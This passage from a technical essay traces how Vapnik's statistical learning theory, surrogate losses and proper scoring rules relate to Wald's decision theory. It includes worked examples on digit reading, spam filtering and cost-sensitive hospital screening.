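The proofs go back to his work in Moscow. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, gave sufficient conditions for uniform convergence under every distribution, and a necessary and sufficient condition for any particular one. They had drafted these results in July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points out that the note already gives the construction of learning algorithms as the reason for seeking uniform convergence, and that learning machines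 were then a popular subject at Moscow's Institute of Automation and Remote Control. The 1971 theorems, however, concern only events, their frequencies and their probabilities, with no actions or losses. They apply to learning because an error by a given rule is one such event.

The central idea is to count how many different ways the rules can divide a set of examples. If each rule picks out the points on a line to the left of some threshold, the infinitely many possible thresholds can divide $r$ points in only $r+1$ ways. The result is different if a rule can pick out any collection of open intervals between 0 and 1. For any sample, one of these rules covers every point with intervals so narrow that their total length is close to zero. If the points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that rule picks out 100% of the sample, but the probability that it picks out a new point is nearly zero.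 The frequencies therefore do not converge uniformly to the probabilities.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis call the largest number of divisions of $r$ examples the *growth function*, $m(r)$. They prove that it either equals $2^r$ for every $r$, as with the intervals, or never exceeds a fixed power of $r$ plus one. They also prove that, for large enough $\ell$, the chance of a gap greater than $\varepsilon$ anywhere in the class is at most

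$$4\,m(2\ell)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2\ell/8}.$$

The proof replaces the unknown true error with the error on a second sample of the same size, which can be counted. If some rule's training error is far from its true error, its error on the second sample will probably be close to the true error and so differ from its training error. It is therefore enough to show that it is unlikely that any rule has very different errors on the two samples. On the $2\ell$ examples together, the rules produce at most $m(2\ell)$ different divisions. For any one division, the chance that randomly reshuffling the examples into two halves makes the halves very different is small and falls exponentially with $\ell$. Multiplying that chance by the number of divisions gives the bound. If the growth function stays below a power of $\ell$, the exponential factor shrinks faster than the number of divisions grows, and the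 bound goes to zero as $\ell$ increases.

The *VC dimension* $h$, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples that the rules can divide into two groups in all $2^h$ ways. Straight lines can divide three points on a plane in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but no set of four points can be divided in all sixteen. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines on a plane is therefore 3, and that of linear rules with $n$ inputs is $n+1$.

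### The guarantee for a linear digit reader

For yes-or-no questions, Vapnik derives a bound that holds for every function in the set simultaneously. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the true error rate is below the training error rate plus a *confidence term*,

$$C_0=\sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2\ell}{h}+1\right)-\ln\eta}{\ell}}.$$

The postal collection contained 9,709 training examples. If each image is a grid of 16 by 16 grey values, a linear rule for deciding whether a digit is a seven has 256 inputs, so $h$ is 257. At 95% confidence, $\eta$ is 0.05. The numerator is about 257 × 5.325 + 3 = 1,371. Dividing by 9,709 gives 0.141, whose square root is about 0.38.

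So even if the linear rule classified every training image correctly, the bound would show only that it errs on fewer than 38% of new images. By comparison, a rule that always answers "not a seven" is wrong 10% of the time if the ten digits are equally common. The designer would need slightly more than a million examples to bring the term down to 0.05. With the postal data, the term exceeds 1 for a class of functions with a VC dimension above about 3,600, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

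The linear rule's true error rate may be below 38%, because the bound has to cover the worst function in the class under the worst distribution. Vapnik notes that functions with true error rates near one half, which nobody wants to use, are likely to determine the bound's size. He therefore gives a second bound for low error rates, whose gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples rather than to its square root.

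The form of the expression is more useful. The expression depends on the ratio of examples to VC dimension, not on how people write digits. A designer can learn from it that a rule with 256 inputs needs many more than 257 examples, and that a richer class needs even more. But testing a finished reader on fresh images is a much better way to find out how well it works. Once the weights are fixed, the ordinary law of large numbers applies and the VC dimension is irrelevant. On the 2,007 test images in the postal collection, chance typically moves a measured error rate of 5% by only about half a percentage point.

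### Structural risk minimization and the postal results

When examples are scarce, Vapnik recommends keeping both the training error and the confidence term low, a principle he calls *structural risk minimization*. The designer arranges the functions in nested classes, from small to large, and finds the function with the lowest training error in each. The designer then chooses the class with the lowest sum of training error and confidence term.

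Suppose three nested classes have VC dimensions of 50, 257 and 1,000, and their best functions misclassify 12%, 4% and 1% of the 9,709 training images. Adding the confidence terms of 0.19, 0.38 and 0.64 to these error rates gives 0.31, 0.42 and 0.65. ERM over the largest class would choose the function with 1% training error, whereas structural risk minimization would choose the one with 12% because its sum is the smallest.

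For neural networks, Vapnik describes three ways to build such a sequence of classes. One is to vary the number of units in a hidden layer. Another is to limit the size of the weights, which engineers do in practice by adding a penalty to the training average:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(w)+\gamma\,\|w\|^2.$$

This is *weight decay*, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the weights smaller. A third way is to blur the images before the network receives them, so that it cannot react to fine details.

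Vapnik also applies the principle locally. A local method fits a separate function for each new image, using the training images that resemble it. The simplest version is the nearest-neighbours method, which gives a new image the most common label among the most similar training images. A wider neighbourhood contains more examples, which reduces the confidence term, but a simple function will usually fit them less well. His version adjusts both the width of the neighbourhood and the class of functions.

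The five-layer Bell Laboratories network, trained by plain ERM, misread 5.1% of the 2,007 test digits, or about 102. A training method with a special form of weight decay reduced this to 4.1%, and a smoothing transformation of the inputs reduced it to 3.95%. The local method had the lowest error rate of the four, 3.3%, or about 66 digits. People misread about 2.5%. Vapnik got the human figure and the three improved ones from private communications, so he gives few details of how his colleagues obtained them.

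The difference between 4.1% and 3.95% is only three misclassified digits, too small to show which method is better. The improvement from 5.1% to 3.3% is harder to attribute to chance. Vapnik concludes that dramatic gains require new principles rather than minor changes to algorithms. The results fit that conclusion, since every improvement came from restricting the functions or fitting them locally. But he doesn't report a VC dimension for the network or calculate a bound for any of the four methods, so the results don't show that his formula would have predicted their order.

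### What the words now meant

Vapnik defines the loss as the "discrepancy" between the supervisor's response and the machine's, whereas Chow defined it as the cost of a mistake to the machine's owner. The two can differ even when a machine sorts mail. If a clerk labels a badly written four as a nine, a machine that correctly reads it as a four has a loss of 1 under Vapnik's definition, even though its reading sends the letter to the right place.

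In his 1999 overview, Vapnik presents three standard problems that differ only in their losses, and the choice of loss depends on the kind of answer the designer wants. For classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For predicting a number, it is the squared error, whose average is lowest when the prediction is the mean of the possible values. For estimating a probability density, it is the negative logarithm of the density that the estimate assigns to what happened. Minimizing the training average of the squared error is the old method of least squares, and minimizing that of the logarithmic loss is maximum likelihood, so Vapnik could treat much of classical statistics as ERM. A designer can choose squared error in order to estimate a mean, without considering how much harm an error would do.

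The meaning of "risk" also changed. Wald used it for the loss averaged over possible datasets with the state of nature held fixed, while Vapnik uses it for the loss of a fixed predictor averaged over new cases. A small example shows how the two are related.

Suppose mail contains only fours and nines, and a machine can compute only two functions. One calls every character a four, and the other calls every character a nine. Either 60% of the characters are fours or 40% are, and the designer does not know which. If 60% are fours, the "four" function has a risk of 0.4 in Vapnik's sense and the "nine" function a risk of 0.6.

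The designer collects three labelled characters and applies ERM, which selects whichever digit is in the majority. If 60% of the mail is fours, nines are the majority in the sample 35.2% of the time, and ERM then selects the wrong function. That function has an *excess risk* of 0.2, meaning its risk is 0.2 above the lowest in the class. The average excess risk over all possible training samples is 0.352 × 0.2, or about 0.07. This average is a risk in Wald's sense, and it is a property of the training procedure, not of either function. With 101 examples instead of three, ERM selects the wrong function only about 2% of the time, and the average excess risk falls to about 0.004.

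### Back into Wald's theory

ERM therefore fits into Wald's theory. The state is the unknown distribution, the data are the training examples, the action is choosing a predictor, and the loss is the excess risk. The training procedure is the decision rule, and one can compare it with others, such as ignoring the data and always selecting "four". That rule's average excess risk is zero if fours are in the majority and 0.2 if nines are, while ERM's is about 0.07 in both states.

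In this example, ERM is the minimax rule, and it is also the Bayes rule for someone who thinks the two states equally likely. But suppose the designer has good reason to assign probability 0.9 to a majority of fours. The average excess risk of always selecting "four" is then 0.02, which is lower than ERM's. Even three nines in a row would leave the probability of a majority of fours at about 0.73, so the designer should still select "four". Deriving the instruction to minimize the training average from Wald's theory requires a prior, a worst-case criterion, or enough examples to make the difference between the rules unimportant.

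Wald would also have compared all possible rules, whereas ERM only looks for the best function in a class the designer has chosen. If every function in the class is poor, as in this example, more data will not help. But the designer does not have to supply a prior, because Vapnik's bounds hold for every distribution. The bounds do assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and this assumption may fail if the predictor's outputs influence later cases.

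David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made the connection with decision theory explicit in 1992. He started from the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984. In that model, a learner receives examples of an unknown yes-or-no function and must find, with high probability, a rule that is seldom wrong. Haussler replaced the yes-or-no function with arbitrary outcomes and the learner's guess with an arbitrary action, and he assigned a loss to each pair of outcome and action, as in decision theory. His examples include bets on horse races, where the loss is money, and medical diagnoses, where it depends on how serious the misdiagnosis is.

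Haussler then applied Wald's scheme a second time, to the training procedure. The unknown distribution is again the state of nature. A *regret* function assigns a number to each pair of distribution and learned rule, and the average regret over training samples is a second, higher-level risk. The PAC standard is the special case in which the regret is 1 if the learned rule's risk exceeds the lowest in the class by more than $\varepsilon$, and 0 otherwise. The higher-level risk is then the probability that training fails, and under the standard it must be below a small number $\delta$ for every distribution. Haussler recognized that one could instead average over a prior on distributions, and he called the choice between the two approaches part of a long-standing, unresolved debate in statistics. He kept the worst case because he was generalizing a worst-case model. Like Vapnik, he assumed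 that the outcome does not depend on the learner's action.

The table puts Wald's inspector, Chow's cheque reader and the postal reader side by side.

| | Wald, 1950 | Chow, 1957 | Vapnik, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose loss it is | The experimenter's | The machine owner's | Nobody's in particular |
| What it measures | Consequences of an action in a given state | Cost of each misreading or rejection | Discrepancy from the supervisor's answer |
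| What is minimized | Risk averaged over a prior, or worst-case risk | Expected cost for each set of voltages | Average loss on the training examples, sometimes with a confidence term |
| Which rules compete | All decision rules, including randomized ones | All assignments of actions to voltages | Functions in a chosen class |
| What deals with the unknown state | A prior or the worst case | Known frequencies and noise | Training examples and a bound for every distribution |
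| Whether a rational chooser must comply | Wald claims only that his criteria are reasonable | No such claim | No such claim |
| What the resulting system pursues | Nothing; the rule is a mapping from data to actions | Nothing; the circuit applies fixed factors | Nothing that the theory specifies; it treats the system as a function |

The last row matters most for the question of agency. In Vapnik's theory, the training procedure is what searches for a low loss. The theory applies to any function in the class, whatever happens inside the machine that computes it. A low risk is evidence that the machine will read similar mail correctly, but it isn't evidence about whether the machine represents outcomes or values anything.

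### Whether the norms disappeared

Machine learning can be read as having kept Wald's arithmetic and dropped his concern with how someone ought to act. Vapnik's 1991 paper supports this reading. The designer needs no utilities and no prior, and the result is a claim about how close two averages are. A designer who ignores the claim may get a bad digit reader but violates no axiom of rational choice.

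Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, give reasons to think that part of the older theory survived. They classify ERM as frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how it would perform over repeated samples, and regard it as a direct descendant of classical estimation methods. Vapnik's bound fits this classification because it concerns all the training samples that might have been drawn. A designer can therefore use it to assess a procedure before seeing any data, as Wald recommended.

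Dominitz and Manski are less happy with how machine-learning researchers assess their predictors in practice. Researchers usually train on some data and count errors on other data. They may divide one collection into several parts and test on each in turn, or compare many methods on one shared test set, as in the postal results. Dominitz and Manski object that such tests cover one realized training sample and do not show how a predictor would perform in a population unlike the one tested. They want researchers to list the populations that might have produced the training data together with those in which someone will use the predictor, and to evaluate the whole procedure across all of them. They favour the procedure with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available action.

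Their main example is a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. The patient's welfare is 1 if healthy and watched, 0 if sick and watched, and 0.8 if treated aggressively in either case. The doctor should therefore treat whenever the probability of illness is above 0.2. Minimizing the number of wrong predictions would instead mean predicting "healthy" up to a probability of 0.5, and a doctor who followed that prediction would leave a patient with a probability of 0.25 untreated. Watching that patient lowers expected welfare by 0.05 compared with treating, while watching one whose probability is 0.9 lowers it by 0.7. A procedure that makes the first mistake in 28% of training samples therefore has the same expected regret, 0.014, as one that makes the second in 2%, although counting errors would rank the two very differently.

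This is a strong argument for bringing back the costs wherever someone knows them. The whole proposal is harder to carry out. Dominitz and Manski discuss a model that predicts blocked arteries in emergency-room patients from over 16,000 facts about each patient, and they concede that applying Wald's theory to problems of this size is not yet computationally tractable. A reviewer of their draft also objected that machine learning, whatever its lack of rigour, had produced breakthroughs unimaginable 15 years earlier. Dominitz and Manski replied that the progress came mainly from more data, faster computers and new methods such as deep networks, and not from the tests. But the methods are difficult to separate from the tests, because researchers used shared tests to find out which new methods worked.

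Their proposal is also evidence for the first reading, because nobody would need to argue for evaluating predictors by the welfare of the people affected if most researchers already did so. Vapnik kept Wald's practice of judging a procedure over all possible samples, but he left out the consequences for the person who acts on the result. He also assumed that future cases resemble past ones.

In *The Irrational Decision* (2026), Benjamin Recht, who works on machine learning and optimization at Berkeley, argues that people have extended mathematical optimization far beyond the problems it suits and now treat it as a general standard of rationality. He thinks it suits problems with an unambiguous, measurable and stable objective, provided that the people concerned accept an optimized solution. Sorting mail by postal code comes close to meeting these conditions. Recht thinks other decisions should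 rest on moral values and on forms of expertise that nobody has managed to formalize.

In *The Irrational Decision by Recht* (2026), a machine-learning researcher reviews the book and agrees with it, partly from experience. After years of minimizing average losses, the reviewer had begun to approach other matters by looking for a measurable objective and a systematic way to optimize it. The reviewer writes that this habit conceals that the objective is often a poor proxy, that the uncertainty may be too great for any one answer to stand out, and that a decision that is best on average may not be best for a particular person. The last point follows from the definition of risk as average loss. A reader with an error rate of 3.3% may misread one person's unusual sevens almost every time.

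Recht's historical account has a weakness, because many of his examples of misplaced rationalism come from clinical trials, public health and policies based on behavioural economics, and few of the people involved took their ideas from machine learning. They could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. The axioms of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage are a more likely source of the belief that a rational person maximizes an expected value. ERM does not support that belief, since Vapnik's theorems apply only after someone has chosen the loss, the class of functions and the data.

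## Classifiers trained on a loss that stands in for the real one

Vapnik's digit classifiers are judged by their error counts, but engineers seldom train a classifier by minimizing that count directly. A classifier for yes-or-no questions usually computes a score and answers yes if the score is positive. If a small change in the weights moves an image's score from −0.30 to −0.29, the answer and the error count stay the same. The gradient of the error count is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction to move in. Trying every possibility is also impractical, because linear rules with 256 inputs can divide 9,709 examples in more than $10^{400}$ ways. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) that finding the function with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable for many classes of functions.

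Engineers instead minimize a *surrogate loss*, a stand-in for the count that is easier to minimize. If the right answer $y$ is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the score is $f(x)$, then the product $m = y f(x)$ is the *margin*. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. Three common surrogates are functions of the margin. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules into one, uses the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

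| Margin | Error count | Hinge | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3.00 | 7.39 | 2.13 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

All three losses slope downward wherever the classifier is wrong, so a small change in the weights now changes the loss. They differ in how heavily they penalize a bad mistake. An example with a margin of −5, perhaps because it was mislabelled, adds 6 to the hinge loss and 148 to the exponential loss.

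The surrogates are also convex, so if the score is linear in the weights, the average loss has no local minima above the global minimum where a step-by-step method could get stuck. Neural networks lose this advantage because their scores are not linear in the weights. In 2006, Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Networks have since returned to use, and engineers train them on the same surrogates because the gradients remain useful.

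### When a low surrogate loss means few errors

Minimizing a surrogate loss makes sense only if it leads to the same answers as minimizing the real one. Let $p$ be the share of cases with a particular input for which the right answer is yes. The answer with the fewest errors is yes if $p$ is above one half and no if it is below. Bartlett and colleagues call a surrogate *classification-calibrated* if, for every $p$ other than one half, a score with the wrong sign always has a higher expected loss than the best attainable. They prove that a convex surrogate has this property exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of zero and has a negative slope there, as the hinge, exponential and logistic losses do.

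Their example of a failure is a loss equal to $e^{-2m}$ for negative margins and $e^{-m}$ for positive ones. It is convex and always decreasing, but it has a kink at zero. For any $p$ between one third and two thirds, the score with the lowest expected loss is exactly zero. Minimizing this loss would therefore produce the same score whether 40% or 60% of cases are positive.

For calibrated surrogates, Bartlett and colleagues derive a bound on the errors. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier and $R_\varphi(f)$ its average surrogate loss on new cases, and let a star mark the lowest value that any function can reach. Then

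$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\;\le\;R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*,$$

where $\psi$ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, so a classifier whose hinge loss is within 0.02 of the best possible has an error rate within two percentage points of the best possible. For the exponential loss, $\psi(\theta)=1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, and the same gap of 0.02 guarantees only that the error rate is within about 20 points. No better bound of this form holds for all distributions, though a stronger one holds when few cases have a $p$ close to one half. The comparison doesn't make the hinge loss superior in practice, because a gap of 0.02 may be harder to reach with one loss than with another.

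The starred quantities are minima over all measurable functions, which in practice means any rule. Engineers instead minimize over a restricted class of functions, and a spam filter shows how much this can matter. Suppose 90% of emails are spam with one link, and the other 10% are genuine newsletters with twenty links. The filter multiplies the number of links by a single weight $w$ and flags an email if the result is positive. Any positive $w$ flags every email and so misclassifies only the newsletters, which are 10% of emails. But its average hinge loss is always above 1, because the newsletters get positive scores twenty times as large as the spam's. The lowest hinge loss in the class is 0.945, at $w=-0.05$, and that filter flags nothing, so it misclassifies all the spam, which is 90% of emails.

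This doesn't contradict the theorem. An unrestricted function could score one-link emails 1 and newsletters −1, with no hinge loss and no errors. The trained filter's hinge loss is 0.945 above that minimum, so the theorem allows an excess error of up to 94.5%, and the actual excess is 90%. Adding a constant to the score would fix this example, but a designer can't always tell what is missing from the class.

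Later theorists identified the same gap. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) points out that results based on convergence to the best possible predictor require a class of predictors that is either very rich or happens to contain the surrogate's optimum. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) finds no elegant bounds on how far a classifier's error exceeds that of the best in its class when the ideal classifier lies outside the class. A large neural network is closer to the unrestricted case than the link counter, though it still learns from limited data.

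### How cross-entropy produces probabilities

A classifier trained with hinge loss ideally learns a score of 1 wherever yes is the more frequent answer and −1 elsewhere. A case where the probability of yes, $p$, is 0.51 therefore gets the same score as one where it is 0.99. Some other losses train the classifier to estimate $p$. A loss is *proper* if a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the lowest expected loss by reporting it, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse.

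The most widely used strictly proper loss is the log loss, or *cross-entropy*. If the forecast is $q$, the loss is $-\ln q$ when the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it does not. With a true probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

and its derivative with respect to $q$ is

$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the minimum is at $q=p$. For more than two labels, the expected loss of a forecast $q$ exceeds that of the true probabilities $p$ by $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$. The inequality $\ln t\le t-1$ shows that this difference is never negative and is zero only when $q_i=p_i$ for every label. The logistic loss is the same loss written in terms of a score $f$, which converts to the forecast $1/(1+e^{-f})$.

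Squared error is also strictly proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not. Someone who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if they report 0.7, but only 0.3 if they report 1. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use this case to distinguish their setting from Wald's. In Wald's theory, a loss compares an action with the unknown state, so the distance between a forecast and the true probability is a valid loss. A training program never observes the true probability, so it can only compare the forecast with the outcome, and averaging the absolute difference between those two does not give the distance between the forecast and the true probability.

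### The decisions inside a training loss

Log loss is connected to decisions, even though it doesn't measure anyone's money or health, because every proper loss for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of the losses of people who act on the forecast. Buja and colleagues trace this result to psychometric work in 1966 and to Savage in 1971, and credit its most general form to the statistician Mark Schervish in 1989.

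The building blocks are simple decision problems. In each, a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$ and not acting one of $p(1-c)$, so a person with these costs should act when the probability is above $c$. If that person relies on a forecast $q$, the loss is $1-c$ when the event happens and $q$ is at or below $c$, and it is $c$ when the event does not happen and $q$ is above $c$. Add up these losses over all values of $c$ with a weight $w(c)$, and the total is

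$$L(1,q)=\int_q^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad L(0,q)=\int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc,$$

where the first expression applies if the event happens and the second if it does not.

A constant weight of 1 gives $(1-q)^2/2$ and $q^2/2$, half the squared error. A weight of $1/(c(1-c))$ cancels one factor in each integral and leaves $-\ln q$ and $-\ln(1-q)$, the log loss. The error count puts all its weight on $c=1/2$, where a miss and a false alarm are penalized equally. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2009) tabulate these weights and several others, including the one corresponding to boosting, and show that the weight at $c$ measures how sharply the lowest attainable expected loss curves at that probability.

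Log loss therefore gives decisions with extreme thresholds far more weight than squared error does. Its weight is 4 at $c=0.5$ and about 101 at $c=0.01$. Because the cost ratio is $c/(1-c)$, the weighting amounts to equal emphasis on every order of magnitude. People for whom a miss costs between one and ten times as much as a false alarm count as much in total as those for whom it costs between ten and a hundred times as much. (This holds when each person's two costs add up to one, and a different scale would change the weights.)

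An engineer who trains on log loss has in effect chosen this population of users, usually without knowing it. The choice does not matter if the trained model can forecast every probability correctly, since one model is then best for all of them. If it cannot, improving the model for some thresholds may make it worse for others. Buja and colleagues express this as an inequality, in which the lowest average loss that a single model can reach is at least the weighted total of the lowest losses that separate models, one for each $c$, could reach. They warn that log loss, because it puts so much weight on both ends of the threshold range, can produce a model that classifies badly at both.

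Evaluation measures involve similar choices. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed that for a calibrated classifier this area also corresponds to a mixture of decision problems, with a distribution of cost ratios that the paper describes as undesirable.

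### A screening example

A hypothetical hospital screens people for a disease. The loss is 1 for an unnecessary follow-up and 20 for a missed case, so the hospital should follow up when the probability of disease is above 1/21, or about 0.048. The people fall into two groups of equal size, with 2% ill in the first and 10% in the second. Two models correctly predict 0.02 for the first group but are wrong about the second, where one predicts 0.04 and the other 0.30.

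| | Low-risk forecast | High-risk forecast | Average log loss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.212 | 0.65 |
| Model 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.228 | 1.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.65 |

Model 1 has the lower log loss. But both its forecasts are below the hospital's threshold, so the hospital follows up nobody and misses every case, at an average cost of 1.2 per person (half of 0.4 plus half of 2). With Model 2, the hospital follows up everyone in the high-risk group. False alarms cost an average of 0.9 per person in that group, and the overall average cost is 0.65, the same as with perfect forecasts. Choosing the model by log loss would nearly double the hospital's costs.

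The mixture formula explains the reversal. A wrong forecast causes wrong decisions only for users whose threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. In the high-risk group, the affected thresholds for Model 1 run from 0.04 to 0.10, which adds 0.034 to the group's log loss. For Model 2 they run from 0.10 to 0.30, which adds 0.116. The hospital's threshold of 0.048 falls in the first range, so Model 1 leads it to the wrong decision. But log loss also counts users at all the other thresholds in both ranges, so Model 1 still has the lower log loss. It has the lower squared error too.

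As a remedy, Buja and colleagues propose designing a proper loss whose weight is concentrated near the thresholds that matter. They use weights of the form $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$, whose average threshold is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. For the hospital, taking $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=20$ gives the weight $(1-c)^{19}$, with an average threshold of 1/21. Model 1's excess loss is then about 2.3 times Model 2's, so the tailored loss favors Model 2, the better model for the hospital. Spreading the weight over a range also helps because a hospital rarely knows its costs precisely. Buja and colleagues expect the largest gains for simple models, such as linear ones, that cannot fit all the probabilities at once.

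### Leaving the costs to the user

The example supports the objection that machine learning replaced the consequences of acting with a formula that is easy to minimize. The usual reply is that the consequences are still considered, but later, when each user applies their own threshold to the probabilities the model estimates. One hospital may follow up when the probability is above 1/21 and another, with fewer staff, when it is above 1/5. Neither has to train a model or reveal how it weighs the possible errors.

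If the forecasts are the true probabilities given the inputs, the reply is correct for every user. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) makes this point but adds that learning such a predictor would take too much data and computation in most problems.

A weaker condition is *calibration*, which requires, for example, that the event happen in 30% of the cases that receive a forecast of 0.3. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that when forecasts are calibrated, no rule for turning them into actions has a higher expected payoff than taking them at face value, whatever the user's payoffs are. Model 1 is not calibrated, since 10% of the people who receive its forecast of 0.04 are ill. A hospital that checked this forecast against its records could correct it and reduce its average cost from 1.20 to 0.65. In 2024, Hu and Wu used such gains to measure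 miscalibration, as *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) recounts. Their measure, the Calibration Decision Loss, is the largest gain that recalibration could bring in any decision problem.

Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, however. A model that predicts 0.06 for everyone is calibrated, because 6% of the people are ill. The hospital's best response to that forecast is to follow up everyone, at an average cost of 0.94, which is 0.29 more than with the badly calibrated Model 2. Yet the constant forecast has a log loss of 0.227, slightly better than either model's. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) divides a user's shortfall into a part due to miscalibration, which recalibration can remove, and a part it calls grouping regret, which arises when a model gives the same forecast to people with different risks. Measures of calibration do not detect grouping regret.

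So the reply holds when the forecasts are calibrated and fine-grained enough around the user's threshold, the user knows their own costs, which was the difficulty with Chow's table, and the forecasts don't change the outcomes. Under these conditions, the hospital makes the decision. If the cost of a miss doubles, the hospital lowers its threshold from 1/21 to 1/41, and the model's forecasts stay the same. The model and the threshold together may be an agent in the as-if sense, but the outcomes are weighed in a rule that the hospital controls.

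### Putting the decision back into training

When one user's costs are known in advance, an engineer can train on them. The simplest method of *cost-sensitive learning* multiplies the loss on each sick person by 20. With weighted cross-entropy and unlimited capacity, the model learns the output

$$\frac{20p}{20p+(1-p)},$$

which is above one half exactly when $p$ is above 1/21. The low-risk group gets 0.29 and the high-risk group 0.69. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives a rule for changing the proportions of the training examples to similar effect. But for the Bayesian and decision-tree methods he considered, Elkan recommended training on the data as they were and applying the costs to the estimated probabilities afterwards. He thus came down on the side of the reply.

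*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) shows when that advice fails. Its example has two measurements, and the probability of a positive label depends on the ratio of the first to the second. The best boundary is a straight line whose slope depends on the costs. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 5, the best decision is yes when the first measurement is above about −0.8 times the second. Because the two labels are mirror images of each other, a linear model trained on ordinary cross-entropy uses only the first measurement, and its boundary is vertical. Changing the threshold moves the line sideways but cannot tilt it, so no threshold recovers the best decisions, even though the linear class contains them.

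They prove that certain piecewise linear losses built from the table of costs do not have this problem if the class contains the best boundary and satisfies a mild technical condition. For yes-or-no questions, one such loss is the hinge loss with a separate weight for each label. Weighted cross-entropy, the more popular choice, can still fail under the same conditions. They then trained linear models on 500 examples per run and measured the cost of the resulting decisions, averaged over 100 runs.

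| Training | Constructed example | German credit | Student performance | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.412 | 0.796 | 0.785 | 0.726 |
| Cross-entropy, then a search for the best threshold | 0.395 | 0.685 | 0.841 | 0.741 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.364 | 0.627 | 0.782 | 0.746 |
| Piecewise linear loss | 0.353 | 0.625 | 0.792 | 0.716 |

Training on the costs clearly helps on the first two problems. In the credit data, one kind of error costs five times as much as the other. Training on these costs lowers the cost by about a fifth compared with plain cross-entropy, though accuracy falls from 69% to 58% with the piecewise linear loss. When Finocchiaro and colleagues also let the credit model defer a case at a cost of 0.5, much as Chow's machine could reject a character, the piecewise linear loss reduced the cost from 0.699 to 0.538.

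The last two columns are weaker evidence. Both problems have three labels. The differences between plain cross-entropy and the two cost-sensitive losses are within the standard errors, so the paper's claim that cost-sensitive losses consistently do better is too strong. The gaps also narrowed when a four-layer network replaced the linear model, as one would expect if the problem comes from restricting the class of models.

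Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas extended this idea to larger decisions in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022). A delivery firm, for example, may predict travel times and then compute the fastest route. Suppose two roads take 30 and 40 minutes. Predictions of 36 and 35 are close to the truth but send the van down the slower road, which adds 10 minutes. Predictions of 10 and 60 are far off but lead to the right choice. Elmachtoub and Grigas define the loss as how much worse the resulting decision is than the best one, which here is the extra travel time. Like the error count, this loss changes in jumps, so they train on a convex surrogate for it.

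### Forecasts for many users at once

A model trained on one hospital's costs may serve another hospital badly. Researchers have recently looked for forecasts with a guarantee that covers a whole set of users. Shengjia Zhao and colleagues introduced *decision calibration* in 2021. Ordinary calibration groups cases by their forecast. Decision calibration, as *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) explains, groups them by the action the forecast leads to, and requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group. Suppose half of the low-risk group has a true rate of 0.01 and the other half has a rate of 0.03, and a model swaps the two rates. Its forecasts are miscalibrated, but their average of 0.02 is correct, and the swap does this hospital no harm because it follows up neither half.

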